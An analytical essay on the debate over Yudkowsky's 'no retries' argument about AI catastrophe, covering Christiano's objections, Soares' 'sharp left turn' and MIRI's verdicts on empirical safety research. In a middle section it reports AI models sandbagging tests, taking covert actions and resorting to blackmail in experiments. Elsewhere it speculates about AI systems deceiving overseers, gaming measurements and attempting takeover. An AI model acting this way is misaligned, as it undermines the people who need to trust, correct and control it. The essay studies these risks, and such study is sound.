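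Yudkowsky used the phrase "fallacy of composition" against his imagined French official, who mistakes many clashes with German soldiers for many tries at the war. The plan for successive generations does not depend on that mistake, because its supporters can accept that the whole chain gets only one try and still offer a reason to expect success. They would commit a fallacy of composition only if they concluded that the chain is safe because each link is probably safe. The 98 per cent example shows why that would be a mistake.

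His comments on gradual change are more relevant. Mars Observer travelled toward Mars gradually, and the Germans crossed the border one battalion at a time, but neither NASA nor France could correct its mistake along the way. In a podcast passage that Harms quotes, Yudkowsky also imagines an AI system that proposes an alignment method and makes early predictions about it. The predictions all come true while the new system is too weak to kill anyone, but people then strengthen it beyond that point and die. This is the same as the billion-dollar problem, except that the AI system giving the advice may also be dishonest.

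Someone in the thread, evidently Yudkowsky, accepted part of the plan. He wrote that beyond some level of ability, a superintelligence could easily align its successor. He was less sure about a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a vast number of AI systems as capable as the best human minds. But if those systems could stabilise the world and notice when they could not align the next system, he would count that as a victory. He and the plan's supporters therefore disagree about whether people can get a trustworthy system to that level, and the no-retries claim does not cover that question.

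### Extinction threats and wars

A commenter asked what extinction threat people would *not* call one-shot. Extinction is always irreversible, so if "one-shot" means only "irreversible", it adds nothing to the statement that AI could cause extinction. If it refers to a first attempt, someone has to decide which attempts count. The commenter could just as well claim that people first tried to survive AI in 2019, with the language model GPT-2.

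Several people answered that global warming is different. If a tax or a new energy source does too little, governments can see the result and try something else. With a superintelligence, a failed attempt may prevent all later ones. The no-retries claim therefore has some content, because it describes what a failed attempt does to the people who made it.

The objection is still right that little follows from the no-retries claim alone. Another of the commenter's examples was a generation of genetically engineered people who are much cleverer than everyone else and turn out to be psychopaths. The reply, evidently from Yudkowsky, was that such a project could be one-shot for all humanity but that he thought this class of problems "significantly easier" than AI. If two one-shot problems can differ so much in difficulty, being one-shot cannot by itself make one of them nearly hopeless. The no-retries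 claim may still be a good premise, but the pessimistic conclusion needs other premises as well.

The objection that Germany's attack succeeded despite being equally unrepeatable is also about difficulty. The commenter who raised it added that a country at war only has to make fewer mistakes than its enemy, whereas a space probe has to survive heat, vibration, radiation and vacuum however badly anyone else does. The commenter agreed with Yudkowsky that alignment is more like the probe, but thought the essay hardly argued for this. The aerospace engineer guessed that an intelligent but recklessly naive team might get a cubesat working on its first try 20 to 40 per cent of the time, but would have about a 0.3 per cent chance at the much harder task of landing a probe.

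Another participant noted that the odds between two intelligent players are closer to 50 per cent in a single contest than in a series. A player who wins 70 per cent of single games, for example, wins 84 per cent of best-of-five matches. If AI systems are the stronger side, having only one contest might therefore be good for people.

People and AI systems may not get the same number of tries. People lose permanently if one takeover succeeds, while an AI system whose first attempt fails may be able to try again, especially if nobody noticed. One commenter guessed that AI systems would get somewhere between 10 and 1,000 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would give them about a 10 per cent chance of taking over and a thousand would make a takeover practically certain, so the guess is too wide to show whether a takeover is likely.

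A supporter of Yudkowsky's view answered that the gap in intelligence matters more than the number of tries, since nobody worries about having only one game of chess against a baby. The questioner replied that nobody can work out human society in advance, as a player can with chess, and that the first AI system to attempt a takeover would have no experience of doing so. The war objection thus succeeds against any direct inference from having one try to probable failure. To answer it, the pessimist needs a further bridging premise, that the AI system will be vastly more capable than its opponents.

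### When reasons can be given elsewhere

The critic who thought Yudkowsky believes far more than the essay shows accepted that he may give his other reasons elsewhere. But the critic added that if Yudkowsky holds a stronger view than the essay states, someone who attributes that view to him isn't necessarily attacking a straw man. That person may be responding to his other writings, or may think the reasons in them are too weak. This is fair, because a defender who sends critics to other texts cannot object when they criticise those texts.

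Writers often divide an argument between several texts, which is legitimate if readers can find the other reasons and those reasons support the missing premise. *Irretrievability* mostly meets this standard. Yudkowsky writes that people will see how hard alignment is once they have grasped "three or four of the fundamental obstacles" and as many of the curses on the field. In footnotes he gives examples of both, such as changes of conditions at higher capability and narrow margins for error, and refers readers to *AGI Ruin*, which contains the arguments about the leap from safe to dangerous conditions. These arguments may not convince readers, but they are more than a restatement of the no-retries claim.

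The same defence would be a motte-and-bailey if a writer used the lack of a retry to make disaster seem nearly certain and mentioned other reasons only after somebody objected. It would also fail if the other text only referred readers back to the no-retries claim. Yudkowsky's remark that the one-shot idea is devastating to his opponents comes close to the first fault, but the footnotes were in the essay before anyone commented on it.

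In his defence of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Harms calls it a "101-level book" and thinks that a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares has probably made a mistake. He says their pessimism comes from many years of looking for solutions and finding none. That is a respectable reason, but other people can't easily assess it. Christiano has also worked on the problem for years and is more hopeful, so a reader who relies on experience has to decide whose experience to trust.

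Harms also says that the book argues for a claim about the world, not for any particular level of confidence in it. Yet he reports that Yudkowsky and Soares call that claim "an easy call", which sounds very confident. If they had called it easy in the book and then, under criticism, denied having asked readers to be confident, that would be a motte-and-bailey. But Harms wrote the defence, so it is not evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares retreated.

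He noticed a similar problem in his own argument. He had said that the book's title would still be true if terrorists used a superintelligence to kill everyone, although the book is mainly about AI systems that take over by themselves. In a footnote he admitted that this was "motte-and-bailey adjacent", but he kept the point because misuse would be another reason to stop development, as the book recommends. Since he said openly that he was changing the reason, readers could judge the new one separately.

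Sometimes readers cannot find the reasons. The aerospace engineer had looked for MIRI's answer to the hope that AI systems will do alignment research, and found little beyond an unsatisfying podcast conversation. Harms says that MIRI's staff have written a lot about it, including in the book and its online supplement. Both may be reporting honestly. Yudkowsky and Soares do give an answer on page 190 of the book, where they argue that an AI system clever enough to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust. But they assume there that only an AI system cleverer than humanity's geniuses could help, which supporters of gradual succession deny.

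### Evidence that lessons carry over

Experiments on language models give some support to both sides. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* bases its hopeful case partly on how well instruction-following generalizes. Researchers have found that models trained to follow instructions in one narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also follow instructions in other languages or about programming. A model has probably already learned what following instructions means from the text it was trained on, so it needs few further examples.

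A 2025 study that the critics cited points the other way. It tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models for covert actions, including sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The researchers' countermeasures made covert actions less common but did not eliminate them. One of the researchers joined the discussion and said that some sandbagging persisted even when the prompt gave the model no goal and the researchers had checked that the model was not confused. He agreed that current models do not scheme consistently, but he expected new techniques to keep reducing misbehaviour without eliminating it. He also warned that even if tests found no misbehaviour, that would not prove the problem was solved.

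The reply was that scheming this rare is less worrying, because models that seldom scheme usually report one another. The respondent had also looked into an Anthropic experiment in which a model resorted to blackmail. Removing a line that told the model to do anything to achieve its goals made blackmail far less common, and adding an instruction not to subvert company policy reduced it to a few per cent.

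Countermeasures that reduce misbehaviour without removing it belong in or near the model's middle row. They count against the uselessness claim, because the researchers learned how to make the systems better behaved.

A critic argued that the study should shift opinion towards MIRI. If someone had given such a result a 25 per cent chance, while a view like MIRI's implied at least 75 per cent, then by Bayes' theorem the result would at least triple the odds on MIRI's view, raising an even chance to 75 per cent or more. But the critic admitted that MIRI's side had probably not recorded any predictions about when scheming would appear. The two sides also disagreed about whether the behaviour counted as scheming, and unless they agree on that, this calculation means little.

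None of the tested systems could have taken over the world, so the results do not show what a system would do if it could. When instruction-following spreads from English questions to programming, the subject changes but the model has no more to gain from disobeying. Sandbagging by o3 shows that training can leave a fault behind, but not that a stronger system with the same fault would use it to seize power. More useful evidence would come from applying the same countermeasures to increasingly capable models and measuring whether the remaining misbehaviour shrinks. Someone would still have to judge whether the trend continues once a system is able to take over, and a system that knows it is being measured could deliberately produce a reassuring trend.

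## How proponents have judged empirical safety research, and on what grounds

Yudkowsky and Soares have publicly judged many research programmes, most of them harshly. Christiano's charge would be much stronger if those verdicts rested on the no-retries claim alone, rather than on bridging premises, such as poor transfer or too little time, or on reasons unrelated to retries.

### Yudkowsky's verdicts in 2021

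Nine months before *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky called most work in the field "mostly fake or pointless or predictable" in an online chat with mostly anonymous participants, transcribed in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He blamed people's preference for projects that they know will succeed and lead to a paper. He thought this preference ruled out all real research from the start.

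Yudkowsky also complains that this work teaches him nothing he could not have said before the paper was written, which sounds like the uselessness claim. The complaint has some merit, because if someone gives a result a 95 per cent chance and it appears, then by Bayes' theorem it can raise their probability for any hypothesis by a factor of at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05. But he was describing existing papers, not every experiment people could run, and he listed no predictions in the chat that anyone could compare with those papers.

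One participant told Yudkowsky that he underestimated the value of solving small problems. Yudkowsky replied that they probably disagreed about how much time was left and how hard alignment is, and that he did not put less value on solving small problems "over decades". He expected people to face a dangerous, unreadable AI system with only a pile of papers on small problems. His judgment rests on the bridging premises that alignment is hard and that little time is left.

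He treated interpretability as an exception. He called Chris Olah, one of its pioneers, exceptional for working on a path to anything important at all, but predicted that Olah would get "far too little done far too late". He expected researchers to be admiring a pattern in one layer of a network when they needed to know whether the system was plotting to kill them. This objection is a forecast about the pace of research and does not involve retries.

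Yudkowsky saw enough value in experiments to want to run some himself. He had a few machine learning ideas to try, which he called stupid, and wished for a team of vetted colleagues who would not publish the results. Someone suggested Redwood Research, which another participant described as a new group for running alignment experiments that people like Christiano and Yudkowsky all consider obviously valuable. Yudkowsky said "Maybe!" and doubted only whether Redwood had shown enough skill at building AI systems.

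The no-retries claim does appear in the chat, in an argument about training. Yudkowsky imagines teaching a young AI system that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain contexts and then making it far more intelligent. He expects its general grasp of arithmetic to override the special lesson. He likewise thinks that training a weak system not to manipulate people would leave a patch that its general planning skill would later get around. Developers could not then correct the system, because its bad output would have killed them. Yudkowsky predicts this failure because he thinks the patch will not carry over to the smarter system; the lack of a retry explains why the failure would be final. One participant objected that a useful system would need deeper corrections than a patch, and that designers would see signs of trouble earlier.

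Another participant proposed using AI only for well-defined tasks where people understand why an action is good before they approve it. This would give them time to study early AGIs. Yudkowsky answered that no AI system under such supervision is powerful enough to save the world. He again relied on a bridging premise, that other developers will soon build something dangerous. But he dismissed the plan to study early AGIs as having fun with AIs while waiting for a miracle, and gave no reason to think that people would learn too little from it.

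Yudkowsky was equally sceptical of scalable oversight, in which AI assistants help people check the work of more capable systems. He argued that a superintelligence could fool or manipulate the people reading its explanations, so they would need a reason to trust it before reading them. When a participant said that the plan did not start with a superintelligence, he replied that someone with stolen code would end the world long before such a slow method finished. Neither argument relies on the no-retries claim. Christiano disputes the first because he thinks that, in almost every field, checking research is much easier than producing it.

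### Soares and the "sharp left turn"

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares judged research programmes one at a time. Most of his objections concerned a "sharp left turn", his term for the point when an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not. He illustrated it with the invention of contraception, as Yudkowsky had in *AGI Ruin*.

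| Programme | Verdict | Main reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful AI: train AI systems to be honest, then ask whether they are plotting | Misses the problem | Nobody knows how to keep a system honest through the turn | Bridging premise (transfer) |
| Eliciting latent knowledge: train a second system to report what the first one knows | Assumes the problem away | The first system may outgrow the second one's ability to read it | Bridging premise (transfer) |
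| AI services: divide work among narrow systems | Goes round the problem | The parts are too weak, or one is dangerous, and rivals build general systems anyway | Bridging premises (capability and competition) |
| Natural abstractions: find concepts that very different minds share | Attacks the problem but will probably fail | He doubts the theory behind it | Unrelated to retries |
| Concept extrapolation: make AI systems notice when their training is ambiguous | Worth doing, but shallow | It does not show how to aim a powerful system at a goal | Bridging premise (transfer) |
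| Interpretability | Deserves more effort | It helps, though it is unlikely to be enough alone | Bridging premise (transfer) |

Soares, for example, objects to eliciting latent knowledge by imagining scientists who scanned animals' brains throughout evolution and learned to tell from the visual cortex what the animals were seeing. Their tools might work well as far as the apes, then fail when people began to think about abstract mathematics. Similarly, the second AI system might report the first one's thoughts accurately until the turn and then lose track of them. A defender of the plan replied that Soares seemed to be saying only that it might not work, and that the discussion was too vague to help. The complaint is reasonable, because the comparison describes a possible failure without showing how likely it is.

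Stuart Armstrong led an experimental programme on concept extrapolation. His group gave a system labelled pictures of faces in which the expression always matched a word written on the image, then unlabelled pictures in which the two differed, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. The system was supposed to notice that its labels could refer to either the expression or the word, and ask a person which was meant. Armstrong wrote that philosophy and mathematics had run their course, at least for now, and that practical experiments would produce the next theoretical insights.

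Soares was happy for people to try such things early and thought it would be embarrassing not to, but he doubted that they would help anyone aim a powerful system at a chosen goal in the first place. Rob Bensinger, his colleague at MIRI, compared the two problems to building a safe bridge and a safe elevator. Both men questioned whether work on one problem would carry over to the other, and Soares asked Armstrong for an example of work on image classifiers that would still help after the turn.

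Soares wrote, "I full-throatedly endorse humanity putting more effort into interpretability." He thought interpretability could solve the hard problem by itself only if the tools kept working after the turn, the system was one that people could aim, and the tools gave them enough understanding to aim it. He was sceptical of all three but expected better tools to help even if they didn't solve the problem.

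In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares says he is pessimistic largely because almost nobody is working on the parts of alignment he considers central. He calls it "flatly false" that his pessimism comes from believing the problem extraordinarily difficult. He writes that if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent plans aimed at those central parts, he would start to think the odds might be favourable, even while doubting each plan.

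The arithmetic supports him if the plans are independent. If each has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent for five plans and about 87 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) for a hundred. However, Soares raises the same objection against many of the plans. If a sharp left turn would defeat them all, their failures are closely linked, and adding more such plans helps much less.

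He also warned that the people in most of his dialogues were imaginary, and that he had probably simplified some of their ideas into stupider ones. His list is therefore a poor basis for rejecting the real programmes.

### Research that also makes AI more powerful

Soares gave a different reason for caution in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He expects that if researchers understood in detail how current AI systems work, they would find an incredible mess. Untangling it might help them direct a system, but it would also show them where the system wastes effort or makes mistakes. He predicts that the first big capability gains would come before the first big alignment gains. Interpretability may therefore bring dangerous systems closer, though he calls it an important foundation for a future science of artificial minds.

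Soares fears interpretability research partly because he expects it to teach people a great deal. This reason has nothing to do with retries, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that empirical safety research is useless. He could still consistently believe that people would learn the wrong things first.

A commenter in another discussion had several times heard a cruder version in conversation, in which AI is a race between two cars, alignment and capabilities, with capabilities ahead. On this view, research that speeds up both cars brings disaster closer, so people should do only research that helps alignment alone, such as abstract theory. The commenter thought this was wrong, but admitted that perhaps almost nobody held the whole view. Someone else asked whether anyone really wanted to stop empirical safety research, and suggested that some people merely doubted its usefulness and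 thought it also benefited AI companies.

The race is a misleading picture if alignment research needs capable systems to work on. A commenter under *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* wrote that the Wright brothers, who are sometimes praised for solving steering before they added an engine, spent much of their time making better gliders. According to the commenter, they collected their own aerodynamic data after finding the published data unreliable, and they solved the control problem quickly once they had a glider good enough to work on. This is a good example of capability helping control, although a bad glider could kill only its pilot.

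For his second obstacle, Soares imagines officials deciding which companies may build stronger AI systems. One company says that its AI rarely uses bad words, another that its tests show no deception yet, and a third that its AI systems will report one another. Without a mature science of AI, he thinks, officials could not tell a real solution from a false one. He would accept much stronger evidence, such as several teams being able to hand-write small programs that do parts of what trained AI systems do, or to predict strange faults before seeing them. These are empirical tests of understanding, so he is objecting that current evidence is too weak to justify letting a company proceed.

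Only the third obstacle is about the first critical try, and Soares applies that idea to theories. Even a good theory of how AI systems think would have to work in conditions where nobody had tested it. He compares this to Newton's mechanics, which predicted the motions of the planets very well but would fail for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. Newton's formula for momentum is wrong by less than one part in a billion for a satellite moving at 8 kilometres per second, but at half the speed of light the true momentum is about 15 per cent greater than the formula gives.

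The no-retries claim is as much a reason to distrust a theory as to distrust an experiment. Soares calls worrying about this third obstacle "something of a luxury", because nobody is close to a theory that accurately predicts even the laboratory results. This remark would be odd if his low opinion of research came from the no-retries claim.

### MIRI's own research and the turn to policy

MIRI judged its own work harshly too. A MIRI staff member wrote, under a 2017 draft by Yudkowsky that MIRI released years later, that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to work on themselves. Some MIRI researchers were still making progress, but too slowly given how soon its leaders expected AGI. Much of this research was mathematical theory, so MIRI's criticism of other people's experiments was not simply a preference for its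 own theory.

The same staff member hoped that "hundreds of people" would try hundreds of different approaches, after which much of the field could move to whichever had worked best, which amounts to trial and error on a large scale. The staff member's one reservation was that nearly everyone working full-time on alignment was making unrealistically optimistic assumptions, for example that alignment would generalise as well as capabilities. MIRI preferred research that was unlikely to succeed but would help if it did. Yudkowsky and Soares had not reviewed the comment, so it is weaker evidence of their views than their own writing.

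MIRI has since made policy its priority, and it published a new mission and strategy in January 2024. Soares had already cited the first two obstacles in 2023 when he recommended that people stop building stronger systems and look for another route, such as copying human minds into computers. In April 2026 Yudkowsky published an essay called *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. An organisation can want a ban and still value experiments, but if it no longer expects research to succeed in time, it will naturally put less of its own effort into it.

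The same worry about time and competition appeared in the comments on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. One commenter placed much of their remaining hope in interpretability, because it might catch an AI system going wrong early enough to turn a critical failure into an ordinary one. Somebody, possibly Yudkowsky, replied that the company would keep going anyway, "because otherwise OpenAI will catch up", and that everyone would die later. They questioned what interpretability would change in the long run, even if it saved people on one particular day.

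This objection is about institutions, and it assumes that catching a system planning a takeover would not persuade governments or rival companies to stop. Clear evidence of such a plan might be more persuasive than any argument made so far, and if so, producing that evidence would be one of the best reasons to fund interpretability.

### Judging a line of research by one attempt

The thirteenth and fourteenth disagreements in Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* are a better criticism of these verdicts than the first. In the thirteenth, he complains about hasty generalisation from one version of a technique. This is a logical error, because the claim that interpretability can help means only that some way of using it works, and the failure of one version does not refute that.

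Christiano adds that Yudkowsky readily accepts that a future AI system might find some way to cause trouble that nobody can name now, but is much less willing to accept that future researchers might find some way to stop it. Christiano thinks anyone who wants to reject a line of research should at least answer the strongest existing proposals, and then ask whether the objections would remain hard to overcome as people learned more.

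Soares can answer this criticism by pointing to a general obstacle. If every way of training an honest system must survive a sharp left turn, and no known way would, he need not examine each version separately. His argument would then be as strong as the case for expecting the turn. Yudkowsky's remark about scalable oversight is more open to the criticism, since he said only that he had not seen a plausible story in any particular design. That is a reason for doubt, but researchers may still come up with such a story.

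Christiano's fourteenth disagreement applies the point to interpretability. He thinks Yudkowsky knows little about the current state of the field and is unreasonably pessimistic about how much researchers could understand and what they could do with that understanding. He agrees that the problem looks hard and that many people are too optimistic, and he might sympathise with a moderately confident pessimist. Knowledge of the field matters because "far too little done far too late" is a forecast about its progress.

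Christiano makes a similar complaint about corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it. MIRI looked for a coherent formula for corrigibility and found none. Christiano considers this weak evidence that the goal is unworkable, because MIRI would fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve. He also notes that society has spent very little effort on alignment. Soares agrees, and blames the poor prospects on this lack of effort, whereas Christiano concludes mainly that nobody yet knows how hard the problem is.

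Christiano partly agrees with Yudkowsky about the quality of existing work. He believes that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because researchers choose whatever is easiest to work on. This is a milder version of Yudkowsky's complaint about publishable papers. Yet Christiano also expects to learn a great deal from experiments, so a person can have a low opinion of much current research without believing that empirical safety research is useless.

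### Theory and iteration

Other critics object to Yudkowsky and Soares's attitude to evidence in general. In a discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett and colleagues, one commenter called the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "somewhat anti empirical". The book describes AI models behaving badly, but the commenter was fairly sure that Yudkowsky and Soares would have reached the same conclusion even if none of this had happened.

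A remark by Soares in 2022 gives this complaint some support. Some people had told him that if he was right, language models would turn out to be mysteriously bad at ethical questions, and everyone could change their minds then. Soares objected that he didn't predict this, and that he expected little more advance evidence than people already had. He was right to correct them, but if he and people with rival views expect nearly the same results until the critical try, experiments can do little to settle who is right, and he has to rely on argument.

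Another commenter in that discussion defended the book by saying that current systems keep misbehaving in ways nobody expected, even at this easier level of difficulty. If such surprises (*E*) are evidence for disaster (*H*), their absence must be evidence against it, because P(*H*) is a weighted average of P(*H* | *E*) and P(*H* | not *E*). The evidence from their absence may be much weaker, but a pessimist who counts the failures must also give the successes some weight.

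Evidence from weak systems has also changed Yudkowsky's picture of how AI would develop, but did not make him more hopeful. In the 2021 chat he said he had been unpleasantly surprised by how simple a design could produce AI systems that generalise. He had once argued that fast progress would need tricks such as a system improving itself. He now thought that systems might reach human level or somewhat beyond without such tricks, and might stay there for a while, though he was not sure this delay would help.

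The commenter who described the two cars argued that even if nobody can build a whole safe AGI by trial and error, people may be able to improve its components that way. They can also test the connections between components by replacing the dangerous ones with harmless stand-ins, as programmers do when they test software. For instance, researchers could test a monitor and an emergency shutdown with a weak system in place of a dangerous one. Such a test might miss a fault that only a dangerous system would exploit, but it would find many others.

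The same commenter argued that giving up experiments would gain little if trial and error cannot work and lose a lot if it can. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that it cannot work, and that replacing experiments with theory would then raise the chance of survival from 1 to 2 per cent. If it can work, the same change would lower the chance of survival from 50 to 20 per cent. The overall chance of survival would fall from about 11 to about 6 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone who thinks experiments will probably fail may still have good reason to continue them.

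In the comments on the 2021 chat, a defender of Yudkowsky compared some alignment work to developing stronger metals for a bridge to the Moon. Steel allows a taller tower than iron does, but they argued that no metal will make the bridge possible, because the Moon moves relative to the Earth. A critic compared Yudkowsky's attitude to that of someone who concludes from nutrition and genetics that exercise can't build muscle, and suggested that such a person should try the gym for a month anyway. The bridge is the weaker comparison because astronomers know how the Moon moves, while nobody has a comparable theory showing that current alignment methods cannot work.

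Yudkowsky seems to rate theory above trial and error, as one of his critics in the 2026 thread said. The plans that Soares credited with attacking the hard problem were also mostly theoretical, with interpretability the main exception. But neither man thinks theory is close to sufficient. Soares guessed that research like the MIRI theorists' would take a century to give people enough understanding at the past decade's pace.

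The 2021 chat is also good evidence for Yudkowsky's denial that anyone at MIRI planned to get everything right by pure theory. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, proposed running powerful AI software only if it came with a mathematical proof that it would stay within safe limits. Checking such proofs takes little computation. He mentioned a 500-line program that quickly verifies a library of 38,000 theorems, and an AI system that could already prove 56 per cent of them.

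Yudkowsky asked what the theorem would say. People can prove that a neural network's arithmetic is accurate to within some margin, but they cannot learn from this whether the system is trying to harm anyone. Omohundro gave the example of a robot butler that must not leave the house, a rule that engineers can express in terms of physical locations. Yudkowsky did not answer that example directly, but argued that even with a much more readable kind of AI, a large gap would remain between what people could prove and what they wanted to be true.

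He made these objections nine months before Christiano's charge, so he did not invent his position in 2026 to escape criticism. In a footnote to *Irretrievability*, he says that mathematics cannot prove an AI system safe even in principle, and that MIRI knew this from the start. He blames the contrary story on people who saw mathematics in papers and did not understand its purpose, which he declines to explain.

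MIRI's older statements make the misunderstanding easier to excuse. In an earlier account of its strategy, MIRI required developers to state and check every basic assumption behind their case that a system was aligned, and to be able to explain what problem each part of the system was working on. Meeting that requirement would take far more understanding than anyone has of current AI systems. A reader could easily mistake it for a plan to do without experiments.

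### Alchemy

Yudkowsky prefers to compare present AI development to alchemy, though he considers metallurgy a more polite comparison. In another footnote to *Irretrievability*, he imagines AI developers protesting that they have observations and recipes that work. He replies that medieval alchemists had plenty of both but did not know what was happening inside their mixtures and could not predict which new recipes would succeed.

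He chooses the comparison with alchemy because of what AI companies promise. Many people in AI have grand theories about controlling superintelligence, whereas nineteenth-century metallurgists did not usually claim that their metals would make people immortal. He would accept a comparison with metallurgy for someone who works on current language models and makes no claims about later ones. But he adds that this metallurgist would be piling up uranium bricks to heat an inhabited city while refusing to speculate about dangers nobody had yet observed.

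The comparison is fairer to the plans than to the research. Alchemists could not look inside a mixture, but researchers can record every number in a neural network and change any of them to see what happens, although they still cannot interpret most of what they record. Soares writes that the kind of understanding that would let people predict strange faults in advance is mostly absent but "not entirely absent", and he credits the hard work of many researchers. A commenter on the same essay found it odd to say that AI had become less of a science just when people had working machine intelligence to study.

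The history of alchemy also supports doing experiments. Chemists inherited equipment and techniques from the alchemists, and they learned what substances are made of largely by weighing, heating and separating them. Better theories mattered a great deal, but chemists needed careful measurements to find and test them. An alchemist who cannot predict what a mixture will do has good reason to test small amounts of it and to avoid heating large amounts in the middle of a town.
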